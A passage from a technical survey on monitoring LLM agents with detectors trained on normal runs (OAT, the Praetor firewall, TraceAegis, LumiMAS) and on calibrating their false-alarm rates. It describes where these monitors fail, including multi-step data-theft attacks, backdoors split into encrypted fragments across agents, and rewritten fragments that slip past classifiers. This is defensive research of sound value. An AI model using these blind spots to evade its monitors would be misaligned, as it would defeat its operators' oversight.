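In one failed run, the agent had to find the oldest hospital in the United States and the electric-car chargers near it. A Wikipedia look-up failed at step 6, and the agent made up an answer at step 7. OAT gave step 7 a very high score and the wrong final answer a more moderate score. In another run, the agent failed to identify the right tool at step 1. OAT missed this but gave high scores to steps 4 to 10, where the agent followed a poor plan, and to step 11, where it reported that it could not get the data. Yeh and colleagues suggest that OAT missed step 1 because successful runs contain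 similar remarks early on, before the agent finds another way.

### How well OAT finds faulty steps

The table gives results on the 88 failed runs, averaged over runs. OAT flags either the three highest-scoring steps in each run or every step that scores above a threshold, set so that 20% of steps in the held-out successful runs exceed it.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
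| One step picked at random | 0.284 | 0.246 | 0.255 | 0.529 |
| GPT-5 | 0.217 | 0.183 | 0.181 | 0.515 |
| One-class SVM | 0.311 | 0.695 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
| Isolation forest | 0.314 | 0.691 | 0.411 | 0.589 |
| OAT, top three steps | 0.321 | 0.706 | 0.420 | 0.629 |
| OAT, calibrated threshold | 0.443 | 0.484 | 0.435 | 0.629 |

GPT-5 did no better than picking a step at random, so OAT's large lead over it is little evidence of OAT's quality. The SVM and isolation forest are more informative comparisons because they also learn from successful runs but score each step separately. OAT beats them by only 0.024 in F1, and part of that may come from the decision rule. Their precision and recall are close to those of OAT with the top-three rule, which gives an F1 of 0.420. Flagging every step would give an F1 of roughly 0.35, since about a fifth of the steps are faulty. Learning the path therefore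 seems to improve detection a little over one-class scoring of individual steps.

An AUROC of 0.629 is weak. If the scores of sound and faulty steps followed bell curves with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of sound steps would catch only about 12% of faulty ones.

The task is also easier than monitoring live runs. Every test run had failed, so OAT only had to locate the fault. In ordinary use most runs have no fault, and a threshold that flags 20% of normal steps would flag at least one step in about 79% of successful seven-step runs if the steps were independent. (A later section covers what a threshold pooled over steps can guarantee.) Yeh and colleagues also acknowledge that an unusual step doesn't necessarily explain the failure.

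The same OAT model was also tested on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents built on GPT-4o, to see whether the learned paths carry over to other systems. These runs average 20 steps, and only the first decisive error is labelled. OAT reached an F1 of 0.225 with the top-three rule and an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.152 and 0.584 for GPT-5. The AUROC is higher than on the original benchmark, but the two are hard to compare because the labels mean different things. The test also left out the SVM and isolation forest, so it does not show whether OAT did better because it learned the paths.

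Because GPT-4o's activations are not public, Yeh and colleagues transferred the detector by running GPT-4o's transcripts through Qwen and adjusting the resulting activations to match the variances and correlations of the training data. The adjustment used all 184 test runs but not their labels. When they estimated it from four-fifths of the runs and tested on the remaining fifth, every measure fell, and OAT was only competitive with GPT-5. An operator moving the detector to a new system would therefore first need a batch of runs from that system.

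OAT's clear advantage is speed. It took 7 milliseconds per run on MCP-Atlas, compared with 4.2 seconds for GPT-4o and 39.6 seconds for GPT-5. That speed requires the operator to save the activations while the agent works. Extracting them afterwards takes about a second per run on two high-end graphics processors, which makes OAT only 4 to 35 times faster.

### A list of permitted moves

If a monitor measures how far a run is from normal, the operator has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. The alternative is to list what the agent may do next at each point in a run. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) builds such a list from normal tool calls and uses it as a firewall, called Praetor, that checks each call before it takes effect. The idea comes from the system-call windows of Forrest and colleagues, but Dang adds limits on the arguments of each call.

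The list takes the form of a *finite automaton*, a set of states connected by arrows. A state consists of the latest tool call and up to three calls before it. An arrow leads from one state to another if the log contains that move, and the firewall drops states that the log visits too rarely. Each arrow also carries limits on the arguments of the next call:

- A number must lie between the smallest and largest values in the log, with 5% of slack at each end.
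- A choice from a fixed set must match one that appears in the log.
- Free text must have an embedding close enough to the average of those in the log. The permitted distance is that of the furthest logged example plus a margin of 0.05.
- An argument whose name marks it as sensitive, such as a file path, must exactly match a logged value, even if it is free text.

Suppose the invoice agent's log contains only the usual four-step runs, with payments from £12 to the £90,000 roof bill, and the operator has marked account numbers as sensitive. The automaton then has five states.

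| State | Permitted next call | Limits on its arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Read email | None needed here |
| Read email | Look up vendor | Name resembles earlier ones |
| Look up vendor, after reading | Create payment | £11.40 to £94,500, to an account in the log |
| Create payment, after reading and look-up | Send email | Address and text resemble earlier ones |
| Send email, after the other three | None | |

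The ordinary Harlow Paper run follows the arrows from top to bottom. In the three-branch run, the agent reads the email, looks up the first vendor and then tries to look up the second. There is no arrow for a second look-up, so the firewall blocks it and returns an error. The state doesn't change after a block, so the agent could still pay the first invoice and send a confirmation, but the other two invoices would go unpaid.

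The forged-invoice run makes the right calls in the right order, and its £1,180 payment is well within the limits. The firewall stops the payment only because the account number is not in the log. If the account number counted as free text, its embedding might well be close enough to the others for the payment to go through.

The account limit compares the account with every account the agent has paid before, whereas the company wants it compared with the one the look-up has just returned. The limit would allow Harlow Paper's money to go to another supplier, and it would block an honest payment after Harlow Paper changed banks. The range of amounts is weak because it uses the whole support as the normal region, so one roof bill raised the limit for every invoice.

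### What the firewall stopped

Dang tested Praetor on attacks from Agent Security Bench, with 1,000 attempts for each of five types of attack in each scenario. In three structured workflows (customer service, operating-system tasks and database administration), 79.0% of attempts succeeded without a firewall. Aegis, a firewall that mostly examines each call separately, cut this to 12.8%, and Praetor cut it to 2.2%. With both firewalls, 0.8% succeeded.

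The difference was largest for attacks that steal data over several steps. Aegis let 35% of these succeed in the structured workflows, while Praetor let none of 3,000 through. A list of permitted tools would have blocked some of them, because 42% of the customer-service attempts ended with a tool that the agent never normally uses. That share was 15% for the operating-system agent, which has 45 tools. In the remaining attempts, the agent used a tool it normally uses, but at a point where the log never showed it being used.

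Praetor let through more attacks on agents with less predictable work, at 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research assistant. Averaged over all five scenarios, attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time.

The firewall also caused 2 of 100 held-out normal runs to fail. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is wide, from 0.2% to 7.0%. The runs were customer-service traces, and the firewall would probably make more wrongful blocks with a travel planner or research assistant. The median delay was 2.2 milliseconds per call, including about 1.6 for embedding text. Aegis took 8.2 to 65 milliseconds, depending on how many tools the agent had.

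Dang took the normal runs from ToolBench and the attacks from Agent Security Bench, which limits what these figures show. Even without an attack, runs from the two benchmarks may differ in the tools they use and how they phrase arguments, and the firewall could have blocked some attacks because of these differences. Sending harmless runs from Agent Security Bench through the same firewall would show how much this matters.

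### How many normal runs does the list need?

A normal move that never appears in the log causes a false alarm whenever the agent makes it. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, show how many runs are enough to record every move. Suppose there are $r$ possible moves and each occurs in an independent run with probability at least $p$. A particular move is missing from all $N$ runs with probability at most $(1-p)^N$, so

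$$\Pr(\text{some move is missing}) \le r(1-p)^N \le r e^{-pN}.$$

To keep this probability below $\delta$, it is enough to collect

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p} \ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

runs. Dang's customer-service automaton has 620 arrows. If each of those moves occurs in at least 1% of runs, about 940 runs will record them all with 95% confidence. If the rarest occurs in one run in a thousand, the number rises to about 9,400. Dropping rare states raises it further, because a move must then appear several times.

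In Dang's results, increasing the log from 500 to 5,000 runs cut benign failures from 2.0% to 0.2%, while attack success stayed low, at 2.6%. Most of the original wrongful blocks involved rare tool sequences, and the rest involved arguments slightly outside the limits.

The length of the automaton's memory also affects how many attacks get through and how many benign failures occur. Dang created 200 attacks that begin with three ordinary calls and end with a harmful one. Every attack got through when states recorded only one earlier call, 45% did with two, and none did with three. But recording four or five calls raised benign failures to 3.2% and 7.1%, because a longer memory divides the same log among more states and leaves fewer examples of each.

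### Relations between steps

Praetor could not check whether the account paid matches the one looked up, even with a longer memory or a larger log. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) try to learn conditions like this from normal runs. Their monitor uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which it records at a gateway between the agent and its tools.

TraceAegis first sorts the tools into levels by the order in which normal runs call them. Tools called in either order share a level. In one example, an agent at a clinic looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description and then consults the relevant departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it can consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. The method splits such a run into two *execution units*, one for each department, that share their opening steps. It then summarises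 when each unit is appropriate.

A new run has to pass a check on its structure and then one on its meaning. A run that consults orthopaedics before looking up any symptoms fails the structural check. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the structural check but fails the check on meaning.

This design might suit the invoice agent better than a strict list of moves. The method could split the three-branch run into three ordinary units, each with a look-up and a payment, and the run would pass. The forged-invoice run would pass the structural check, but it would fail the check on meaning if the learned conditions required the two account numbers to match. Whether they did would depend on how well the method summarised the normal runs.

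Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a healthcare agent and a procurement agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. It reached F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. They also report that it caught attacks by an internal security team at a technology company. The benchmark scores may overstate how well the method works, because Liu and colleagues built the benchmark and its abnormal runs break either the usual order or the consistency of meaning, the two things TraceAegis checks.

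The company could also write the condition down. *Sapien* (2026) compiles a written policy into an automaton and denies any call that matches no rule. It stores the details of completed calls so that later rules can refer to them. A policy could therefore require the agent to pay the account that the look-up returned. This would stop the forgery and still let Harlow Paper change banks once someone had updated the register. Policies can also include repeated and interleaved calls, so the three-branch run need not be a problem. However, *Sapien* doesn't learn from past runs, so somebody has to think of each rule.

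### Teams of agents

When several agents share a task, their interactions can cause faults. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) monitors the team as a whole with autoencoders, which compress their input and score it by how badly they reconstruct it. One receives a sequence of measurements for each agent's turn, such as its duration, the amount of text it used and the number of tool calls, and another receives embeddings of what the agents' language models wrote. A third combines the compressed versions of both inputs.

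The two kinds of input help detect different faults. An agent that queries the same vendor 400 times would stand out in the measurements of duration and tool use, while one that misunderstood its instructions might stand out only in the text. After an alarm, one language model assigns the run to a type of failure or labels it harmless, and another looks for the agent that caused the problem. The system thus combines a light check with a judge that needs more computation, as described in the first section. Solomon and colleagues tested it on seven applications and report that it detected a range of failures.

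Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. In the attack they studied, compromised tools add encrypted fragments of a program to their normal output. The fragments collect in the memories of several agents, and a separate component assembles and runs the program after the agents have finished. The agents behave normally throughout.

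The data consist of 2,082 runs by five language models in two environments, one with a database and one with online services. No fragment appeared in 1,101 of these runs, fragments appeared but never produced a working program in 553, and the attack succeeded in 428.

Fernandez Arias and colleagues fitted a one-class SVM, an isolation forest and a *local outlier factor* detector only to clean runs. The last compares how crowded the area around a point is with the areas around its neighbours. None of the three exceeded an AUROC of 0.7, even when the training and test data came from the same mixture of environments. When trained on one environment and tested on the other, all three performed at or below chance. When they were trained on online services and tested on the database, every AUROC was below 0.5, so attacked runs tended to look more normal than clean ones.

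The failure is surprising because encrypted text looks nothing like ordinary tool output. Fernandez Arias and colleagues attribute it to averaging over the whole run, which diluted a signal present in only one or two steps. Averaging had the same effect on Advani's embeddings. The detectors also had no examples of attacks from which to learn which differences mattered.

The study's headline result is much better, but it comes from a supervised classifier trained on labelled attacks. This classifier flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks with a median of twelve steps still to go, and with about 1% false alarms on runs without fragments. A classifier given only the latest tool output did almost as well, catching between 94% and 100% of attacks at a similar false-alarm rate, so the evidence was visible in single outputs. A one-class detector that scored each output separately, and used the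 highest of those scores for the run, might have done much better than the three that used averages.

Even the supervised classifiers relied on conspicuous fragments. When Fernandez Arias and colleagues rewrote the fragments as ordinary words and withheld the output's length, the version that saw only the latest output caught 30% of attacks, while the version that used the whole run so far caught 44%. Earlier steps therefore helped when no single output made the attack obvious.

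### Which monitors use only normal data?

Abnormal runs can still influence a monitor trained only on normal ones. Its developer may have used them to choose a setting, or may have built in some prior knowledge of what goes wrong.

| System | What it learns from | Other information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| OAT (Yeh and colleagues) | Successful runs | None for the threshold, but labelled failures for comparing design choices |
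| Praetor (Dang) | Verified harmless runs | A list of sensitive arguments, and attacks for comparing memory lengths |
| TraceAegis (Liu and colleagues) | Normal runs | Two chosen kinds of violation |
| LumiMAS (Solomon and colleagues) | Logs from the monitored system | A list of failure types for explaining alarms |
| SVM, isolation forest and local outlier factor (Fernandez Arias and colleagues) | Clean runs | Chosen text statistics |
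| The 99.5% detector (Fernandez Arias and colleagues) | Clean and attacked runs | Labels for successful attacks |
| Failure predictor (Cho and colleagues) | Successful and failed runs | Outcome labels |

LumiMAS is a one-class monitor only if its training logs contain no failures, because an autoencoder also learns to reconstruct faults that are common in its training data. The methods in the last two rows are not one-class monitors, so their results should not count as evidence for one-class monitoring.

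Even the strictly one-class methods need someone to establish which runs were normal, and they use different standards. For OAT, a run was normal if its answer met every requirement, though an agent could meet them all while doing something undesirable. Dang instead recommends collecting the normal runs in a closed test environment with prepared requests, so that no attacker can influence them. The resulting log is cleaner but may not include everything real users ask for.

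### Fixed workflows and open-ended work

A list of permitted moves suits an agent that does the same few jobs repeatedly. A few hundred or a few thousand runs can cover most of its legitimate behaviour, and the firewall can stop a call before it causes harm. Each alarm also has a simple explanation, such as "this payment did not follow a look-up", which a clerk can check. If the alarm is false, an operator can correct it by approving the move. If the workflow is simple enough to write down, a policy is better still, because it can specify how one step should relate to another.

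Such lists are less useful for open-ended work. The research assistant in Dang's tests had 64 tools, and 500 normal runs produced 1,120 states, compared with 450 for customer service. With more states, a log of the same size contains fewer examples of each, so the firewall is likely to block more legitimate work. The variety of normal runs also widens the set of permitted moves, which gives an attacker more of them to use.

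The order of tool calls may also reveal little about whether an agent is doing its job. The automata that Cho and colleagues built have only 7 to 43 states and track just the latest action, yet they can follow almost every step of new runs. On tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a single automaton built from the runs of four language models could follow every step each of them took. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and instructions shape the order of actions more than the model does. They built their automata from failed runs as well as successful ones, so this does not directly test a one-class list. But to predict failure, they needed features of how the agent behaved in each state and labels for past outcomes, with which they reached AUROCs of up to 0.94.

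A learned distance handles variety better, because a new sequence of steps can still be close to familiar ones. It also gives each run a score, so a reviewer with time for only 50 runs a day can start with the strangest. The evidence so far does not support using such distances to block actions automatically. With OAT's AUROC of 0.629, automatic blocking would cause many interruptions for every fault it caught, and the detectors in the backdoor study sometimes ranked attacks as more normal than clean runs.

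Many agents do both kinds of work. A research assistant may search and read in ways nobody could list in advance, but send money or delete files in only a few ways. An operator could restrict payments and deletions to a list of permitted actions, and use distance from normal runs to choose which parts of the agent's other work to review.

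## What can be guaranteed about false alarms

Whether a monitor blocks payments or fills a review queue, the operator needs to know how often it will flag normal runs. The statement "5% of normal runs fall outside the region" can mean three different things:

- *A share of the training runs.* The $\nu$-property of the one-class SVM limits how many of the runs used for fitting fall outside. It does not apply to new runs.
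- *A bound for new runs.* A generalisation bound limits the probability that a future normal run falls outside a region fitted to past ones.
- *A calibrated rate.* The operator sets the threshold with normal runs that played no part in the fitting, and the rate follows from how a new run ranks among them.

### A bound for a slightly larger region

Schölkopf and colleagues proved a generalisation bound for the one-class SVM in their 2001 paper. The detector accepts a run when $f(x) \ge \rho$. Suppose the $n$ training runs are independent draws from a distribution with no discrete components. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every margin $\gamma > 0$ satisfies

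$$P\big(f(x) < \rho - \gamma\big) \le \frac{2}{n}\left(k + \log\frac{n^2}{2\delta}\right).$$

The term $k$ grows as the margin $\gamma$ shrinks, roughly in proportion to $(\|w\|/\gamma)^2$. It also grows with the total slack of the training runs left outside. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the bound becomes uninformative. The theorem therefore gives a useful bound only for a region slightly larger than the one the detector uses.

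"Slightly" refers to the score, and a small difference in score can be a large one in the original measurements. In the earlier example of five payment delays, the SVM with a width of 2.5 days accepted delays of 0 to 3 days, with an offset of 0.450. A margin of 0.05 lowers the cut-off to 0.400. The enlarged region then runs to about 3.7 days and also includes a separate stretch from about 9.4 to 10.3 days, around the odd payment that the detector rejects. A new payment after 10 days would raise an alarm, but the bound would not cover that alarm.

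The constants in $k$ are also far too large to give a useful figure for a log of a few thousand runs. Scott and Nowak's guarantee does cover the fitted region itself, but as we saw, it ensured a mass of only about 85% with 4,000 payments and a target of 95%. Both results allow for the worst region that the fitting could have chosen. Calibration avoids this because the region is already fixed when the operator looks at the held-out runs.

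### Ranking a new run against held-out runs

Suppose the operator has fitted a detector and kept $n$ normal runs as a calibration set, with novelty scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. A new run has score $s$. Its *conformal p-value* is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

This is the new run's rank, counted from the highest score, divided by the total number of runs, including the new one. A small value means that few normal runs scored as high as the new one.

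If the new run is normal and the $n+1$ runs are exchangeable, each of them is equally likely to have the highest score, the second highest and so on. Without ties, the p-value is at most $j/(n+1)$ exactly when the new run is among the top $j$, which has probability $j/(n+1)$. Hence, for any target $\alpha$,

$$\Pr(p \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 199 calibration runs and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor should raise an alarm when $p \le 2/200$, meaning that at most one calibration score is as high as the new one or higher. With 50 calibration runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so no run could raise an alarm at the 1% level, however unusual it was. A 1% target requires at least 99 calibration runs.

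The extra 1 in the formula slightly changes the rule in the first section, which set the threshold so that 50 of 1,000 calibration runs exceeded it. Depending on where the threshold falls between two scores, the expected false-positive rate can be as high as 51/1,001, or 5.09%. If only 49 calibration runs exceed the threshold, the expected rate stays at or below 5%.

Tied scores make the monitor less likely to raise an alarm. If six of the 199 calibration runs share the highest score, a new run with the same score has a p-value of 7/200, or 3.5%, and raises no alarm at a 1% threshold. Ties like this are likely when an encoding only counts tool calls.

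The proof does not depend on the shape of the normal region or the quality of the detector. A detector that scored runs at random would have the same false-positive rate, but it would flag anomalous runs no more often than normal ones.

The guarantee requires that the calibration runs have no influence on the detector. The recalibration procedure of Thomas and colleagues nearly meets this requirement, because it resets the SVM's offset on held-out data. But the same held-out points also help choose the kernel width, and the final detector combines several splits, so each point may have been used for training in one split and calibration in another. As a result, the ranking argument no longer applies exactly. An operator who wants the guarantee can keep a third group of runs and use it only to set the final threshold.

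### The average rate and the rate one operator gets

The 1% in the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new runs. An operator has only one calibration set, and if its runs happen to have low scores, the threshold will be too low and the false alarm rate will be above 1% for as long as the monitor uses that threshold. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how far the actual false alarm rate can differ from the target.

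Let $\ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$. The monitor raises an alarm when a new score exceeds the $\ell$-th highest calibration score. For each calibration run, consider the share of all normal runs that would score higher. If the scores are continuous and the runs independent, these shares are $n$ random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The realised false-positive rate is the $\ell$-th smallest of them, so it follows a known distribution:

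$$\text{realised rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell).$$

For 199 runs and a 1% target, this is Beta(2, 198), with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.7%. The table shows how the spread shrinks with more calibration runs while the mean stays at 1%.

| Calibration runs | Calibration scores that may be as high | Standard deviation of realised rate | Chance that it exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
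| 99 | 0 | 1.0% | 14% |
| 199 | at most 1 | 0.7% | 9% |
| 999 | at most 9 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 9,999 | at most 99 | 0.1% | Almost none |

The standard deviation of the false-alarm rate, as a fraction of the target rate $\alpha$, is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$ for $n$ calibration runs, so low targets need large calibration sets. With 1,000 runs and a target of 5%, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, or a seventh of the target.

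An operator who wants to be fairly sure of keeping the false-alarm rate below 1% can use the same distribution to choose a stricter threshold. The strictest threshold raises an alarm only when a run outscores all $n$ calibration runs, and the realised rate then exceeds 1% with probability $0.99^n$. That probability is 13.5% with 199 calibration runs and falls below 10% once there are 230.

This calculation works for one threshold chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues extend it to all thresholds at once by replacing each p-value $i/(n+1)$ with a larger number $b_i$. They choose these numbers so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers is below $b_1$, the second smallest is below $b_2$, and so on up to $b_n$. The operator can then pick or change the threshold after seeing the data and still have an upper limit on the false-positive rate.

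With 1,000 calibration runs and $\delta = 0.1$, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. A standard bound that adds the same amount to every p-value would raise the smallest to about 0.04, so no run could trigger an alarm at the 1% level. The adjustment still reduces recall somewhat, because a run has to look more unusual to reach the same level.

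### Guarantees for a review queue

Most alarms can be false even when the false-positive rate is only 5%, as the table in the first section showed. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of alarms that are false. Conformal p-values can control this rate too, without any labelled anomalies.

The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ runs from smallest to largest, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th smallest is at most $jq/m$, and flags the first $j$ runs. Here $q$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate, and a batch with no flagged runs counts as having no false alarms. The procedure was designed for independent p-values, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that it still works, since this dependence is positive because high calibration scores raise every new run's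 p-value.

On a day with 1,000 runs and $q = 20\%$, a single strange run needs a p-value of at most 0.0002 to be flagged, which requires at least 4,999 calibration runs. If 20 runs that day score higher than every calibration run, each needs a p-value of at most 0.004, and 249 calibration runs are enough. The method therefore works better for a burst of anomalies than for a single one. The guarantee again holds only on average over calibration sets, unless the operator uses the adjusted p-values.

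An operator might also ask whether a week's runs look abnormal together when no single one stands out. Fisher's combination test sums $-2\ln p$ over the runs and rejects the hypothesis that all are normal if the total is too large. If the conformal p-values share a calibration set, this test raises far more false alarms than its nominal level when it combines hundreds of runs. With $n$ calibration runs, the correlation between any two transformed p-values is only $1/(n+2)$, or about 0.005 for $n = 199$, but its effect on the total accumulates as runs are added.

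Bates and colleagues calculate the effect for large samples with three times as many new runs as calibration runs. A test that should reject 5% of the time when all runs are normal rejects 20.5% of the time on average, and at least 71.7% of the time for the worst tenth of calibration sets. They correct the test by changing its critical value. Using the adjusted p-values also avoids the problem.

### Fifty steps in one run

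So far each run has produced one score. A monitor that can stop an agent partway has to test every step, so false alarms accumulate over the run. If each of 50 independent steps has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the run is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%.

However, the steps in a run are not independent, because they share a task, a context and often a mistake. A difficult request, for example, may raise the scores of all 50. A false-alarm rate of 1% per step could therefore mean a rate per run anywhere from 1%, if the steps always crossed the threshold together, to 50%, if no two ever crossed it in the same run.

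The remedy is to calibrate on whole runs. Give each calibration run the highest score of any of its steps,

$$M_i = \max_t s_{i,t},$$

and compute conformal p-values from these maxima. If the runs are exchangeable, so are their maxima, however strongly the steps within each run depend on one another. With 199 calibration runs and a 1% target, the threshold is the second-highest maximum. The monitor can compare each new step with this threshold as it arrives, and the chance that a normal run ever raises an alarm is at most 1%.

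The relevant sample size is now the number of runs. A log of 50 runs with 100 steps each contains 5,000 scores, but 50 runs are too few to support a 1% false-alarm rate per run.

The guarantee is also an average over short and long runs. Suppose half of normal runs have 5 steps, half have 50, and steps are independent. A threshold that flags 1% of normal runs overall then flags about 0.2% of the short runs and 1.8% of the long ones. If that is unacceptable, the operator can calibrate separately for groups known when a run starts, such as invoice payments and supplier reviews, but each group then needs enough calibration runs of its own.

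Sometimes even whole runs are not exchangeable. If an agent retries a failed task five times, or remembers what a customer asked yesterday, the related runs form a cluster. The operator can then use the highest score in each cluster, provided the clusters are exchangeable.

### Testing a threshold pooled over steps

Yeh and colleagues claim a formal guarantee that OAT's calibrated threshold gives a false-positive rate of at most 20% on in-distribution steps. They calibrate the threshold on step scores pooled from all the held-out runs. The ranking proof does not support their claim, because it requires the new step to be exchangeable with all the pooled steps, and two steps from the same run are usually more alike than two from different runs.

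The guarantee fails in a simple case. The held-out fifth of the 103 successful runs is about 21 runs. Suppose each has seven steps, and all the steps in a run have the same score. The pool then has 147 scores but only 21 distinct values, and its 80th percentile is the 17th lowest of these values. A new run's score is equally likely to have any of 22 ranks among them, and five of those ranks are above the threshold. The expected false-positive rate for steps is therefore 5/22, or 22.7%, which exceeds 20%. The realised rate has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with about 3 if all 147 steps were independent.

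Real steps fall somewhere between these extremes, and with many held-out runs, a pooled threshold should come close to its target for steps. OAT also used its held-out runs to decide when to stop training, so the chosen model probably fits them a little better than it fits new runs. The held-out scores would then be too low, and so would the threshold.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to the failed runs on which Yeh and colleagues tested OAT, because a sound step that follows a mistake can be unlike any step in a successful run. The 20% target is best treated as a setting that trades precision against recall.

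Calibrating on each run's highest score would fix the statistical problem, but it would leave only 21 scores, one for each held-out run. The lowest possible false-alarm rate per run would then be 1/22, or 4.5%. A target of 20% per run would give an expected rate of 18%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

### Thresholds that change during a run

A single threshold for the highest score can miss abnormal steps when some stages of normal work score higher than others. Suppose the invoice agent's steps normally score about 2 when it reads an email and about 6 when it creates a payment. The threshold has to be high enough for payments, perhaps 9, so an email-reading step that scores 8 raises no alarm.

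Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, address this for robots. Their method, FAIL-Detect, monitors robot policies that learned tasks from human demonstrations. The novelty score comes from successful demonstrations, and a separate set of successful runs determines a threshold for each moment:

1. Split the calibration runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the average score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$ and a typical spread $r_t$.
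3. For each run $j$ in the second group, find its largest deviation above the average, measured in spreads: $D_j = \max_t (s_{j,t} - \mu_t)/r_t$.
4. Choose a multiplier $h$ that about 95% of these $D_j$ do not exceed, counting ranks as in the conformal p-value.
5. Raise an alarm when a new run's score exceeds $\mu_t + h r_t$.

This method also uses the maximum over each run, but first rescales the score at each moment by what is normal for that moment. A successful run exchangeable with the second group stays below the whole band with probability at least 95%. If the invoice agent's spreads were 0.5 for reading and 1 for payments, and $h$ were 3, the thresholds would be 3.5 and 9, and the unusual email-reading step would raise an alarm. Since agents do not follow a fixed timetable, an operator might define the bands by type of action instead of by time. The guarantee still holds if the operator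 fixes the averages and spreads before using the second group.

Xu and colleagues tested nine novelty scores on four simulated tasks and two physical ones (folding a towel and cleaning up a spill). The score that was most often the best comes from a network that learns to turn normal observations into Gaussian noise. An observation gets a high score if the network maps it far from the centre of the noise. Computing this score took about 0.04 seconds per time step, compared with 1.45 seconds for an earlier method that samples 256 possible actions at each step.

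With the best-performing score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm) averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robots. If 5% of successful runs raised an alarm, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean a recall of 57%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because an operator would have to choose a score without labelled failures. The physical tests also had at most 50 runs per setting.

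The guarantee sometimes failed when conditions changed. In simulation, bands calibrated under ordinary conditions still worked after the camera moved 10 centimetres partway through a run. On the physical robots, however, some detectors flagged most runs with a crumpled or unfamiliar towel, including nearly all the successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that the robots often succeeded slowly or jerkily in these runs, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Calibrating the bands on successful runs from the changed setting helped, but collecting those runs means operating there before the monitor has been calibrated for it.

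### Checking a stream of runs continuously

A per-run limit of 1% still allows about ten false alarms a day if there are 1,000 normal runs a day, and over a year a false alarm is virtually certain. Sometimes an operator wants a single alarm that means "the agent's behaviour has changed", with a limit on the chance that it ever goes off by mistake. Repeating an ordinary test every evening does not provide that limit, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

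Sequential tests based on conformal p-values solve this by betting against normality. Start with a capital of 1. Compare each new run with all the runs before it, breaking ties at random, to get a p-value $p_i$. Then multiply the capital by $1/(2\sqrt{p_i})$:

$$C_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p_i}}.$$

If the stream is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The average of $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ over that range is exactly 1, so the bet is fair and the expected capital never grows. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, then limits the chance of ever becoming rich:

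$$\Pr(C_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

An operator who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever doing so on an exchangeable stream, no matter how often anyone checks. A p-value of 1% multiplies the capital by 5, so three such p-values in a row at the start raise it from 1 to 125 and trigger the alarm. A p-value of 25% leaves the capital unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

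The comparison set must grow with the stream. With a fixed calibration set, the p-values all depend on the same draw. An unlucky draw would make them too small run after run, and the capital could grow without any change in behaviour. The same dependence invalidates Fisher's test, which also multiplies p-values together.

Continuous checking has its own drawbacks. The capital tends to shrink on normal runs, typically to about 0.02 after 20 of them. Reaching 100 from there takes six p-values of 1% in a row, instead of the three needed at the start. Restarting the bet regularly makes the test react faster but removes the lifetime limit on false alarms. Runs that follow a lasting change also enter the comparison set, so the test may miss the change if the capital does not grow quickly. Finally, as Bates and colleagues note, the guarantee for streaming tests covers only the hypothesis that every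 run is normal, so an alarm does not identify which runs were abnormal.

### If new runs differ from the calibration runs

All these guarantees depend on new normal runs resembling those used for calibration. When they differ, the damage to the expected rate has a simple limit. Let $P$ be the distribution of the calibration runs and $Q$ that of the new normal runs. For any fixed threshold,

$$\Pr_Q(\text{alarm}) \le \Pr_P(\text{alarm}) + d(P, Q),$$

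where $d$ is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of runs. Suppose the company starts to buy from Japan, and 3% of its normal runs now involve yen. If the rest are unchanged and every yen payment raises an alarm, a false-positive rate of 1% becomes $0.97 \times 1\% + 3\%$, or about 4%. Most of the alarms on normal runs would then come from the new suppliers.

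If the operator knows how the mix of work has changed, reweighting the calibration runs can correct the threshold. For example, if foreign payments have risen from 5% to 10% of normal runs, each foreign calibration run should count double and each domestic one about 0.95 times. This works only if payments within each group still look as they did. Reweighting cannot help with the first yen invoice, because no calibration run resembles it.

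## What cannot be guaranteed about missed anomalies

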